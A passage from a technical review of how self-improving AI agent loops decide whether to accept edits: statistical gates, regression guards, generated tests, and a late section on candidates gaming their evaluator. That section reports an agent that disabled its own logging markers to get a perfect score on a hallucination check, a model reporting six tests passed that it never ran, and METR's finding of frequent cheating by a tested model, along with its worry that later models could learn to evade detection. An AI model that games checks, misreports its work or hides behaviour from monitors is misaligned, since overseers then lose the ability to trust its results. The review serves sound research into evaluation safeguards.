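Finally, the coin-toss argument assumes that the candidate has not been fitted to the development tasks. A loop that reuses those tasks can violate this assumption, for the reasons given in the previous section. If the proposer has learned which answers score well on the 40 tasks, a candidate can win eight in a row without being any better on new tasks. ZayxShawn's theorem doesn't cover reuse, but the paper's experiments with prompt edits showed no sign of a problem from it.

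### SAGE's penalty for losses

PACE gives a loss more weight than a win, but only as a by-product of the betting. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, let developers set the weight directly. Their agents keep a skill document, which is a set of written instructions for doing a kind of task, and an existing system called SkillOpt proposes edits to it. They argue that breaking a task the agent already solves is worse than failing to gain a new one. SAGE therefore counts each loss as c wins, where c is at least 1. (The paper writes this penalty as λ, but it is unrelated to the λ in PACE.) If w is the number of wins and l the number of losses, SAGE accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

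- w − c × l is greater than zero.
- The record would be unlikely, at level α, if the true share of wins among tasks that are not ties were only c/(1 + c).
- The losses make up no more than a share τ of the tasks that the incumbent solved.

With c = 1, the second condition is McNemar's test, and the candidate needs 5 wins if it has no losses and 7 if it has one. With c = 2, there must be evidence that the candidate's true share of wins is above two-thirds, so it needs 8 wins with no losses and 12 with one. Setting c, α and τ all to 1 gives the common rule again.

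Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt's gate, which uses the common rule, on five benchmarks and four models: DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6. Both gates had the same number of proposed edits and the same token budget. The regression rate in the table is the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit broke. Each entry is the range across the four models.

| Benchmark | Regression rate, common rule | Regression rate, SAGE | SAGE's lead in final score |
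|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 27.5–39.4% | 0% | 13.6–16.8 points |
| OfficeQA | 38.7–45.6% | 0% | 10.3–16.9 points |
| SpreadsheetBench | 13.5–20.2% | 0% | 1.7–3.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 2.5–9.6% | 0–5.1% | 1.6–11.5 points |
| SearchQA | 2.4–5.9% | 1.3–3.7% | 2.4–8.4 points |

SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. The paired comparison alone accounted for 6.2 points of that lead, and the statistical test added the other 2.5. This result is stronger than PACE's in one respect, because the models are recent and the tasks more varied.

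The reason the scores rose is less clear. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to preventing regressions and say the gains are largest where the common rule causes the most regressions. This fits the results on LiveMath and OfficeQA but not on the other benchmarks. On SpreadsheetBench, SAGE cut regression rates of up to 20% to zero, but its scores rose very little. On SearchQA with GLM-5.2, the regression rate was 2.4% under both gates, yet SAGE's score was 8.4 points higher.

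The paper doesn't report repeat runs or the values chosen for c, α and τ. It also omits the starting scores and the number of edits each gate accepted, so readers can't tell whether SAGE improved the agents or mainly stopped the common rule from making them worse. Wang and colleagues tuned the three settings on held-out data, while the common rule has nothing to tune, which may have given SAGE some advantage. Like PACE, SAGE limits errors only for each comparison, and it reuses its validation tasks throughout the run.

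### An error budget for the whole run

A developer can limit the chance of even one false accept in a whole run by dividing a total error allowance, δ, among the tests. Before each test, the loop reserves a level α_k, and the levels must add up to no more than δ. Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of any false accept is then at most δ, even when earlier results influence later proposals. The proof requires each test to be valid given everything the loop has already seen, and simply rerunning the same tasks doesn't meet that condition.

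One suitable schedule is α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)), whose levels keep shrinking so that the total δ never runs out. With a total of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. If a loop used PACE's bets with these levels, a candidate without losses would need 10 wins in the first test, 19 in the tenth and 31 in the hundredth. A loop that knows it will run 50 tests could instead divide the total equally, so that a candidate without losses would need 18 wins in any test. Wu and colleagues also show that if the strength of the evidence in each test is bounded, a loop with shrinking levels will on average accept only a finite number of changes, however long it runs.

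Wu and colleagues measured the benefit of this protection in simulations where they knew the true effect of every change. In one, they simulated 2,000 runs of a system that adjusted the settings of a numerical integration program over 40 rounds. A simple rule that kept any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks made at least one false accept in 76.5% of runs. Tests with a run-level budget made none and ended with a success rate of 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but they used about nine times as many paired evaluations. Tests with a separate 5% limit for each decision did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations. When the program had to meet a stricter accuracy requirement, even the simple rule made no mistakes, so the run-level tests tripled the number of evaluations without any benefit.

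The two kinds of limit gave different results in a second set of simulations, which mixed helpful, neutral and harmful changes. A false accept occurred in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs with a limit per decision, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with a budget for the whole run. But at least 98.7% of this reduction came from runs whose only false accepts were changes with no effect. Runs with a budget also accepted fewer good changes (5.0 per run instead of 5.4 in one setting), used more evaluations and ended with a lower true score in all four settings. A budget for the whole run therefore makes most sense when a single bad change could do serious or irreversible damage.

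Their one demonstration on a trained model shows that the procedure works when evaluation is fast. An image classifier generated candidate versions of itself by training further at different learning rates. In each round, the system took the candidate that scored best on development images and tested it on 25,000 fresh random draws from a separate pool. The first gained 11.9 points in the test and passed. The second had gained 0.43 points on the development images but lost 0.016 in the test, so the system kept the current version. Each test took about half a minute, compared with more than an hour to train the candidates.

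### SEA's certificates

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built the same idea into a coding agent called SEA, in which separate controllers manage different kinds of change. The gate for harness edits runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It calculates a lower bound on the candidate's gain, at a confidence level that depends on how much of the error budget remains for that test, then subtracts a penalty for how much the edit shifts the reward distribution. The gate accepts the edit if the result is above a small tolerance limit, which may be negative.

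The error budget follows its own schedule. With a total of 5%, the first test gets about 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.026%. After each round, SEA records a certificate that lists the decision, the error allowance it used and the measurements behind it. A person can use the certificate to check later why the system changed, but it doesn't prove that the change was good.

Sengupta acknowledges that the 5% limit may not hold in practice. The component tests have been proved valid individually, but nobody has proved that they remain valid together when the agent generates its own proposals and each edit changes the conditions of the next test. The penalty also depends on a constant that the developer has to guess. A negative tolerance limit allows the same slow decline as Liu and colleagues' rule for chip-design scripts. Wu and colleagues point to research on medical prediction software,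 where Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this kind of decline under the name bio-creep.

The experiments show little about the gate because it was too slow for the full runs on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for all the other controllers together, so Sengupta switched it off. In the one run that tested the gate alone, it accepted no edits. The agent, based on GPT-5.5, nevertheless solved 36 tasks, compared with 29 in a control run with every controller off. Sengupta attributes the difference to chance, since the agent had the same configuration in both runs. If so, chance can also explain the full system's result of 34, which the paper presents as a gain of five tasks over the control.

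### How often the tests miss small gains

The chance that a test accepts a real improvement of a given size is its power. Strict rules have less of it, as one can see from the number of wins they require:

| Rule | No losses | 1 loss | 2 losses | 3 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| McNemar's exact test, 5% | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| SAGE with c = 2, 5% | 8 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
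| PACE, 5% | 8 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| PACE's bets, tenth test of a 5% run budget | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

If a candidate ties on 30 of 40 tasks and has a 70% chance of winning each of the other 10, its true gain is 10 points. The common rule accepts this candidate 85% of the time, McNemar's test 15% and PACE 6%. For a candidate with no effect, the acceptance rates are 38%, 1.1% and 0.4%. If 10 out of 100 proposals have this gain and the rest have no effect, the common rule accepts on average 8.5 good changes and 34 useless ones, while PACE accepts 0.6 good changes and 0.35 useless ones. Most of the changes PACE accepts are therefore real improvements, but it misses more than nine of the ten good changes on average.

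Many agent experiments have too few tasks for a useful test. One experiment in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) uses 8 validation tasks drawn from software issues. With PACE's default settings, a candidate could pass there only if it solved all 8 tasks and the incumbent solved none.

More tasks don't always help PACE, because its bets have a fixed size. With λ = 0.5, the evidence tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks that are not ties. A candidate with 60 wins and 40 losses passes McNemar's test with a p-value of 2.8%, but PACE's evidence is only 0.03, lower than the 0.71 after 6 wins and 4 losses. With λ = 0.2, the evidence would be 7.5, and at the same win rate it would reach 20 after about 150 non-tied tasks on average. Wu and colleagues had this problem in their second set of simulations, where bets of 0.2 were too large for the smallest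 gains. In the numerical integration experiment, they ran several bet sizes side by side and averaged the evidence, which keeps the guarantee as long as the developer fixes the sizes in advance. A developer who expects small gains should do the same or choose a smaller λ.

A shrinking error budget reduces power further. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a modest real gain, where 55% of outcomes favour the candidate, using up to 512 observations. The chance was 28.7% at a significance level of 5% but only 4.6% at the level for the tenth test. A better betting strategy would recover only part of the loss, because no test at that level could have more than a 14.6% chance of accepting the gain with the same number of observations.

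In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such missed gains in a real agent. Their system generated 288 harness changes for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, and tested each on 48 validation tasks. A change had to show with high confidence that it gained enough on failed tasks without altering performance too much on solved ones. Only 2 of the 288 passed. They also ran the changes on 56 separate audit tasks, where between 26% and 39% met the same targets, depending on how the system had generated them. These percentages are rough estimates without a confidence requirement, and some of those changes probably met the targets by luck. But for one rejected change, repeated runs gave strong evidence of a gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks. It had been rejected because, although its estimated gain from failed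 validation tasks was 14.6 points, the lower bound was 3.8 and the rule required 5.

Improvements become harder to confirm as an agent gets better. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of evaluations needed to confirm an improvement grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap between the agent's current score and a perfect one. In their own method, the number of tasks and of repeat runs on each task grows roughly with 1/u². An agent that already solves most of its tasks has only small gains left to find, and a test with few evaluations misses them.

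Whether a strict test is worthwhile therefore depends on the effects of false accepts. If most useless changes are neutral, as with the 3B model in ZayxShawn's second experiment, the common rule may produce a better agent because it keeps more of the real gains. If bad changes often break working behaviour or are hard to undo, a strict test is safer. A loop can also screen candidates quickly on development tasks and run the slower test only on the few that look promising, as Wu and colleagues do. It can combine several promising edits and test them together, which gives the test a larger gain to detect, but a harmful edit may then pass with the good ones.

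## Regression guards against losing what already works

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks. A change to its prompt lets it solve six new ones but makes it fail four it used to solve, so its score rises to 62%. An acceptance rule based only on the score counts this as a gain of two tasks, even though the agent is now worse for anyone who relied on one of those four. Prompt edits can easily have this effect. For example, an instruction to change course after 50 tool calls helps an agent that keeps repeating the same steps but may cut short a task that needs a long search.

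An average can also hide losses on one kind of task. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved a coding agent's harness on a command-line benchmark and then ran it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 75.6% of them, compared with 75.2% with the original harness, a net gain of two tasks. It solved four more tasks from Django and one more from Sphinx, but two fewer from scikit-learn and one fewer from each of two other projects. Differences this small could be chance, but the overall score would hide real losses in the same way.

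A regression guard is a check that blocks or reverses changes causing such losses. SAGE's penalty for losses is one example, but most systems use simpler rules.

### Choosing the tasks

A guard needs tasks that the incumbent can already solve, because a change can't cause a regression on a task the agent already fails. The simplest source is the record of past successes. A second source is tasks that earlier changes fixed. Keeping these in the guard stops later changes from undoing the fixes unnoticed. Programmers have long kept tests for fixed bugs for the same reason. The third source is generated tests, which check parts of the agent's code directly instead of running the agent on a whole task.

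Regression guards made of whole tasks are expensive to run. Checking one candidate against 100 past successes would cost nearly $600 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of about $350 for 60 tasks, and the set of past successes grows with every repair. So developers tend to check only a sample or the most recent tasks.

Many tasks are also flaky, meaning the same agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails them. The model may sample a different answer, a website may change, or a program may run out of time. Suppose a guard contains 50 past successes, and the incumbent solves each of them 95% of the time. An equally good candidate will fail 2.5 of them on average, so a guard that tolerates no losses would block it 92% of the time. If both solved each task 99% of the time, the guard would still block the candidate about 40% of the time.

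Repeated attempts reduce these false alarms. If the guard runs each failed task twice more and counts a loss only when all three attempts fail, it blocks fewer than 1% of harmless changes in the 95% example. However, this also makes the guard less sensitive, so it would catch a drop in a task's success rate from 95% to 50% only one time in eight.

Developers can also exclude flaky tasks at the start. A guard built from tasks that the incumbent solved once will include some lucky successes, which cause false alarms later. Requiring five successes in a row would exclude about two-thirds of the tasks that the incumbent solves 80% of the time. But the guard then tests fewer of the tasks that the agent solves only some of the time, and a small change may well affect those most.

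### Comparing totals on separate sets of tasks

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model improve its own harness. Their loop runs the agent on one set of tasks and groups its failures by cause. The same model then proposes several small edits, and the loop tests each one on that set and on a second set that the model never sees. It accepts an edit if the number of solved tasks rises on at least one set and doesn't fall on the other. To reduce the effect of luck, the loop can repeat the evaluation and add up the results.

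This rule stops gains on one set from offsetting losses on the other, but gains can still offset losses within a set. Whether a change passes therefore depends on how the developer happened to divide the tasks. If each set contains three of the six fixes and two of the four losses from the opening example, both totals rise by one and the change passes. If all six fixes fall in the first set and all four losses in the second, the same change fails.

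The researchers ran the three models on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, on SWE-bench Verified and on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several simulated apps. They used 64 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, leaving out those that depended on unstable websites or needed image input. The table gives the pass rates on the hidden set before and after self-improvement, over two attempts per task.

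| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 23.8% → 38.1% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.8% → 40.9% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld | 45.6% → 55.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The largest gains are much too big to be luck, although GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to one extra success in 66 attempts. Zhang and colleagues stress that no accepted harness did worse on either set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule rejects any edit with a measured loss. The rule used scores on the hidden set to select edits, so that set was not an audit set. The main experiments don't include a run without the guard, so they can't show how much it contributed.

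*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to a stream of tasks. The system works through the training tasks in batches of 40 and proposes changes based on the failures in each batch. It accepts a change if accuracy on the current batch rises by at least a margin δ and accuracy on each of the last R batches falls by no more than a tolerance ε. After each pass through the training tasks, it tests all the accepted versions on a validation set and continues with the best one.

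In the experiments, δ was zero, ε was 0.025 (one task in a batch of 40), and R was 2. A candidate that gained nothing on the current batch and lost one task on each of the previous two would therefore pass. Checking the older batches still makes the rule considerably harder to pass by luck. Suppose a candidate is only as good as the incumbent, and the two get different results on 10 tasks in each batch. The candidate has a 62% chance of doing at least as well on the current batch but only a 24% chance of passing all three checks. A candidate with a 70% chance of winning each of those tasks would pass all three 86% of the time. However, once a task is more than two batches old, nothing checks it directly until it comes up again in the next pass.

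HarnessEvolve had the highest test accuracy in all seven comparisons with three other methods. On a private benchmark of questions about telecom networks, it raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 43.4% to 86.9%, while the best alternative reached 65.3%. Its lead on that benchmark was similar with a DeepSeek model. On the other benchmarks, it led by between 0.7 and 2.9 points.

Better diagnosis seems to explain much of the large gain. Before the loop starts, the agent solves training tasks with access to the correct answers, and the system later compares its failed attempts with these solutions to find the errors. Without that comparison, final accuracy on the telecom benchmark was 57.8% instead of 86.9%. Accuracy fell to 80.1% when Jiang and colleagues removed a separate gate that rejects edits containing training answers or too many examples. They didn't test a version without the regression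 check.

### Counting each broken task

A guard can avoid the problem of exchanges by looking at individual tasks. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, ran the same self-improvement loop on software issues in eight programming languages with three models. Each of the 24 combinations had 20 tasks for the loop, 50 held-out tasks, and three rounds of edits. The loop rated each round by

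selection score = s − 2ρ,

where s is the share of tasks solved and ρ is the share of the incumbent's solved tasks that the new version fails. In the opening example, s is 62% and ρ is 4/60, or 6.7%, so the selection score is 48.7%. This is below the incumbent's 60%, and the change could not become the new incumbent. If the incumbent solves half the tasks, each loss cancels out five fixes.

Yang and colleagues made their rollback rule more lenient than this formula so that one unlucky round would not discard useful work. A dip of up to 12 points, or about two tasks out of 20, does not count against the new version. The loop returns to the incumbent after two rounds without improvement or a single drop of 25 points. At the end, it delivers the best-scoring version, or the starting harness if no later version matched it.

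Held-out scores rose in every language except Python with both Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 24 to 80 points) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (by 15 to 31 points). With GPT-5-mini, no language showed a significant change. The paper's claim that the reported gain is at least zero by construction holds only for the tasks the loop used. On held-out tasks, five of the 24 final harnesses scored below the starting one, by 1.8 to 7.1 points. None of these drops is significant at the 5% level, but they show that a guard with 20 tasks guarantees little about other tasks. Yang and colleagues tested the guard only together with the rest of the loop, so its own effect is unknown.

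In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) look for losses where a change is most likely to cause them. Their agents write lessons from past episodes into a permanent memory. In a preliminary study, many lessons helped with similar tasks but did harm in situations that only looked similar, and broadly worded lessons did the most harm. For example, an agent that loses marks for forgetting to apply a customer's voucher might learn to apply vouchers whenever one is available. This would help with most bookings but annoy a customer who wants to save the voucher for a later trip.

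Their method, falsification-gated self-evolution, requires each lesson to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check it. The system then adds the lesson temporarily and tests it on three sets of cases:

- Cases where the lesson should help. The average gain must reach a minimum.
- Cases chosen to expose the lesson's faults, such as ones just outside its stated conditions and decoys that resemble the original problem. The share of failures must stay below a limit.
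- Past successes. The average loss must stay below another limit, and gains on some cases cannot offset losses on others.

If a lesson helps but fails in a distinct group of cases, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and tests it again. In the voucher example, it might add the condition that the customer wants to use the voucher now. Unlike rejecting the lesson, this can keep most of the six fixes while avoiding the four losses.

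Tang and colleagues report that 3.6% of the lessons their system kept were harmful, that failures on the fault-finding cases fell to 5.0%, and that damage to past successes fell to 1.3%. These results were better than those of other methods for learning from memory and reflection, but the low rates are not surprising because the gate screens for exactly these faults. The paper also reports better task performance, with a success rate of 39.8% on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, which is more independent evidence that the lessons were useful. The method depends on finding good counterexamples, since a lesson may still fail in untested situations.

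### Predicting what an edit will break

Some loops make several edits at once, so detecting a loss isn't enough to identify the edit that caused it. Lin and colleagues address this by requiring a prediction with every edit. The agent that writes the edit records the failure it saw, the cause it inferred, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it may break. In the next round, the system compares these lists with the actual results and reverses edits that the results don't support. Each edit is a separate entry in the version history, so the system can undo one without discarding the rest.

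The system checks an edit only after adopting it, so a harmful change stays in place for at least one round. The benefit is that the same round of evaluation checks old edits and provides evidence for new ones. This arrangement depends on good predictions, and Lin and colleagues found the loop "reliable for fixes but blind to regressions". If a task breaks and no edit listed it as at risk, the system has no direct way to tell which edit broke it. An agent that writes an edit to solve a particular problem has probably thought much less about the tasks that already work.

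The pass rate on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks rose from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds with GPT-5.4. The 77.0% is a development score, because the loop used the same tasks throughout and picked the best round. The final harness also raised the scores of three models from other families by 5.1 to 10.1 points on those tasks, so the gain does not depend on GPT-5.4.

The experiments also showed that useful edits can interfere with each other. With only the evolved long-term memory added, the starting harness did better on the hard tasks than Codex, a harness designed by people. The complete evolved harness scored 53.3% on those tasks, below Codex's 56.7%. Self-Harness could have the same problem, because it merges all the edits that pass in a round, and its published algorithm does not compare the merged version with the old one before adopting it.

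Yang and colleagues adopted the same kind of prediction, and one of their examples shows how lenient the check can be. An edit to the C++ harness came with a long list of tasks it was predicted to fix. The next round's record lists one confirmed fix and four predicted fixes that did not appear. Keeping the edit was clearly right, but the loop marked it as confirmed because the overall score had risen from 10.0% to 62.5%, not because the predictions held.

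Reversing an edit works best when the system stores each change separately, such as in its own file or as an individual lesson. Tang and colleagues keep monitoring lessons after accepting them and stop using any that cause too many violations. A developer can restore an earlier version of trained weights but can't easily remove one lesson and keep the others. Even in a harness, later edits may depend on the one being removed. Rollback also doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime, such as sending messages or changing a database.

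### Generated tests

Software projects usually come with tests, and a loop that rewrites its own code can run them on every edit with almost no extra effort. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how well these tests guard against regressions and whether generated tests work better.

They used mini-swe-agent, a coding agent whose harness is a few hundred lines of Python, and asked GPT-5.4 to revise eight of its modules. The requests came in pairs with the same goal, one asking for a harmless improvement and the other for a similar edit with a hidden fault. For example, a function can safely store its result for reuse if the result depends only on its inputs, but if the function reads the clock, the same edit gives every later message an outdated time. The model wrote 64 revisions of each module, 512 in all. Two people checked whether each revision did what the request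 described (kappa = 0.74). This left 470 revisions, of which 217 changed the module's behaviour and 253 did not.

The generated tests came from a system called TeSearch, which looks for test suites that are small and sensitive. It introduces many small faults into the code, such as a changed comparison or default value, and measures how many of them each suite detects. A language model writes the suites, and the search keeps the best ones at each size, so that a small suite isn't discarded just because a larger one detects more faults. For the guard, TeSearch generated one suite from each original module. The guard rejected any revision that failed a test the original had passed. The table shows the share of behaviour-changing revisions that each kind of test rejected.

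| Module's role | Behaviour-changing revisions | Repository's tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent loop | 17 | 52.9% | 58.8% |
| Running commands | 25 | 72.0% | 92.0% |
| Reading tool calls | 29 | 27.6% | 55.2% |
| Reading actions in text | 25 | 4.0% | 56.0% |
| Prompt caching | 29 | 17.2% | 41.4% |
| Converting messages to text | 35 | 5.7% | 60.0% |
| Calling the model | 38 | 2.6% | 42.1% |
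| Merging settings | 19 | 57.9% | 94.7% |
| All modules | 217 | 25.3% | 59.9% |

The generated tests were better for every module. The difference was largest where the harness formats text for the model or interprets its output, because the repository's tests mostly check that a module does its job and rarely check details such as separators. The generated tests rejected 10 of the 253 harmless revisions, a false-alarm rate of 4.0%, while the repository's tests rejected none. The generated tests took 3.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 5.9 for the repository's tests, and neither needed a call to a language model.

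The generated tests still missed 87 of the 217 faulty revisions. Nearly half the revisions in the experiment were faulty, but the benefit in a real loop depends on how common such faults are. If 20 out of 100 proposed edits had a hidden fault, about 16% of the edits that passed the repository's tests would be faulty, compared with about 9% of those that passed the generated tests. Faults would still build up over a long run, but more slowly. Cheng and colleagues tested individual decisions rather than a full self-improvement loop, so they could not measure whether the better guard leads to a better agent.

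### When a change in behaviour is not a loss

Every behaviour-changing request in this experiment described a fault, so the researchers did not test the guard on behaviour changes that someone wanted. A self-improving agent has to make such changes to solve new tasks. A test suite generated from the current code includes any bugs as expected behaviour, so it may reject an edit that fixes one. The 4.0% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to edits that should leave behaviour unchanged, such as making the code faster or tidier. The rate could be much higher for other edits.

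Programmers deal with this by updating the tests along with the code. In a self-improving system, updating the tests would let the proposer weaken the check on its own work. When a candidate fails a test, it would be safer to run it on whole tasks and reject it only if it does worse there. Developers can also require the proposer to state what each edit should change. Falsification-gated self-evolution takes this approach by letting a lesson alter behaviour within its stated conditions and checking for harm outside them.

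Losing a previously solved task may not be a real loss either. As an earlier section described, an agent that does nothing receives full marks on 23 τ²-bench tasks. If the incumbent passed one of these tasks by doing nothing, and a better agent tries to help the customer but makes a small mistake, a guard built from past successes will report a regression. The same happens when the incumbent passed by exploiting a weak test and the candidate solves the task honestly but imperfectly. A person should therefore look at some of the losses before trusting a guard, especially if the same tasks keep blocking candidates.

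A regression guard can also miss a real loss. Much of the gain in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* came from rules against editing test files. The benchmark adds its own tests on top of the agent's patch, so if the agent has edited the same files, the two conflict and a correct fix scores zero. Across all models and languages, the evolved harnesses did better than the starting one on 256 held-out tasks, and the starting agent had edited a test file on 81% of these. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gain partly reflects the benchmark's grading method. In ordinary software work, maintainers usually want a new test with each fix, so the same rules could make the agent less useful to them, and a guard built from the benchmark's tasks would never reveal this.

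### Strict guards and exploration

A guard that allows no losses can stop a loop if most useful edits break something. It would reject the change in the opening example, which also rules out any later edit that might have repaired the four broken tasks while keeping the six new ones.

A guard that rejected every drop in score would have kept the Darwin Gödel Machine from producing its best agent, because two versions in that agent's ancestry scored lower than their parents. The guard would have blocked them whether the drops were real or bad luck on a small set of tasks. The search might still have found another good agent by a different route, although a variant that always modified the top-scoring agent did worse than the full system. That comparison is suggestive at best, because the variant did not use a regression guard.

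An archive can resolve much of this conflict because it separates the choice of which versions the search may build on from the choice of which version people will use. A loop with a single incumbent has to make both choices together. The rule for entering the archive can be loose, since a weak agent there has no users and may lead to a better one. Far fewer candidates are considered for release, so the developer can apply a stricter rule to them and check each more thoroughly, with a full regression set, repeated attempts and a statistical test. The Darwin Gödel Machine has only the loose rule, because its developers built it to explore rather than to maintain a product.

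Some other systems partly separate the version they search from and the version they deliver. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* lets the search continue from a version whose performance has dropped, but delivers the best version at the end. HarnessEvolve stores accepted versions and chooses among them on a validation set. However, it stores only candidates that pass the regression check, so a version with a large drop is rejected before later changes could make up the loss.

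The strict check should compare a candidate with the version people are using, not with its immediate parent. Otherwise, small losses could add up across versions, as they could under Liu and colleagues' rule for chip-design scripts. This check also would not penalize a candidate for a temporary drop that a later edit had repaired, and an archive should allow such drops.

Exploration has its own risks because the archive keeps agents that do badly on some tasks, and the search continues to run them and their descendants. A low score on a programming task does no harm in an isolated environment, but an agent that deletes files or leaks data could do damage before anyone decides whether to deploy it. The loose rule still needs a few firm limits on what any candidate may do during the search.

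## When the system optimises or edits its own evaluator

A candidate can raise its score by doing its tasks better or by interfering with how the evaluator measures them. A small side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine produced some agents that did the first and some that did the second. Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the system the new goal of stopping its model from reporting tool use that had not happened. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long record of earlier work in its context, it tended to write out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling any tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none of them.

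### A perfect score from a disabled check

The agent's code wrote markers into the log whenever the agent used a tool. The check looked for these markers in the model's text, where they meant the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent earned up to one point for avoiding such imitations. An agent that avoided them could earn a second point if its model used tools in every call. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

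The run lasted 150 iterations, and its second-best agent scored 1.67. That agent's ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use and then tried various remedies, such as deleting invented tool calls from the model's text. The best agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers, against its instructions, and the check had nothing to detect. The problem remained unsolved. An acceptance rule based only on scores would still select this agent, and testing it on more tasks would probably produce the same perfect score.

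The agent changed its own logging code, on which the check depended. It did not change the checking code, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden from it. They report that such cases were more frequent when agents could see the checking code while modifying themselves. They give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown, but hiding the code did not prevent every case.

### How the treatment of cheating changes a measurement

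Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests leading AI models, had this difficulty in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

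METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how METR treats the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
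| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | far outside the tasks' reliable range |

Counting the attempts as failures may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks legitimately, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

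GPT-5.6 Sol was not improving itself in these tests. But if a self-improvement loop counted cheating as success, any edit that made its agent cheat more would look like a large gain. Rejecting candidates that cheat works only as far as someone can detect the cheating, so candidates that hide it well would survive. METR has a similar worry about future models. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring noticed, but if later models showed much less of this behaviour, it would be more concerned that they had learned to evade detection. METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

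### Why no automatic gate is always right

A better check would have caught the agent that removed its markers, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can judge every possible candidate correctly. In their model, a gate is a program that receives an incumbent p and a candidate q and always stops with a verdict. A perfect gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else.

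The proof needs only a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that scores 0, and suppose that V is a perfect gate. Now consider a candidate q that does the following:

1. It runs V to find out whether V would accept q as a replacement for p.
2. If V accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If V rejects q, it outputs 1.

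If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so the verdict is a false accept. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is a real improvement, so the verdict is a false reject. V must either accept or reject q, so it cannot be perfect. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code, as q does.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about other programs' behaviour. Their second theorem goes further, covering a search that can read the proposer's code and only has to return one improvement if the proposer offers any, without judging every candidate. They construct a proposer whose first candidate is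 good only if the search does not pick it, and whose other candidates are all copies of the incumbent. Picking the first candidate makes it bad, and picking a copy brings no improvement. If the search returns nothing, the first candidate is good and the search has missed it.

Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on each candidate. A program that uses no randomness could try every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the gate's exact chance of accepting the candidate, and accept it if that chance is at least half. This program would be a perfect gate, which the first theorem rules out.

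Keeping the gate's code secret stops the proposer from deliberately writing q, but it doesn't restore the guarantee either, because q still exists and the gate would still judge it wrongly. The protection weakens as the proposer learns from the gate's decisions. A gate that changes its internal state between decisions has a different q for each state.

The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that must always stop with an answer. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the loop. People may still judge candidates unreliably, but these theorems cannot show that they do.

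### What time limits recover

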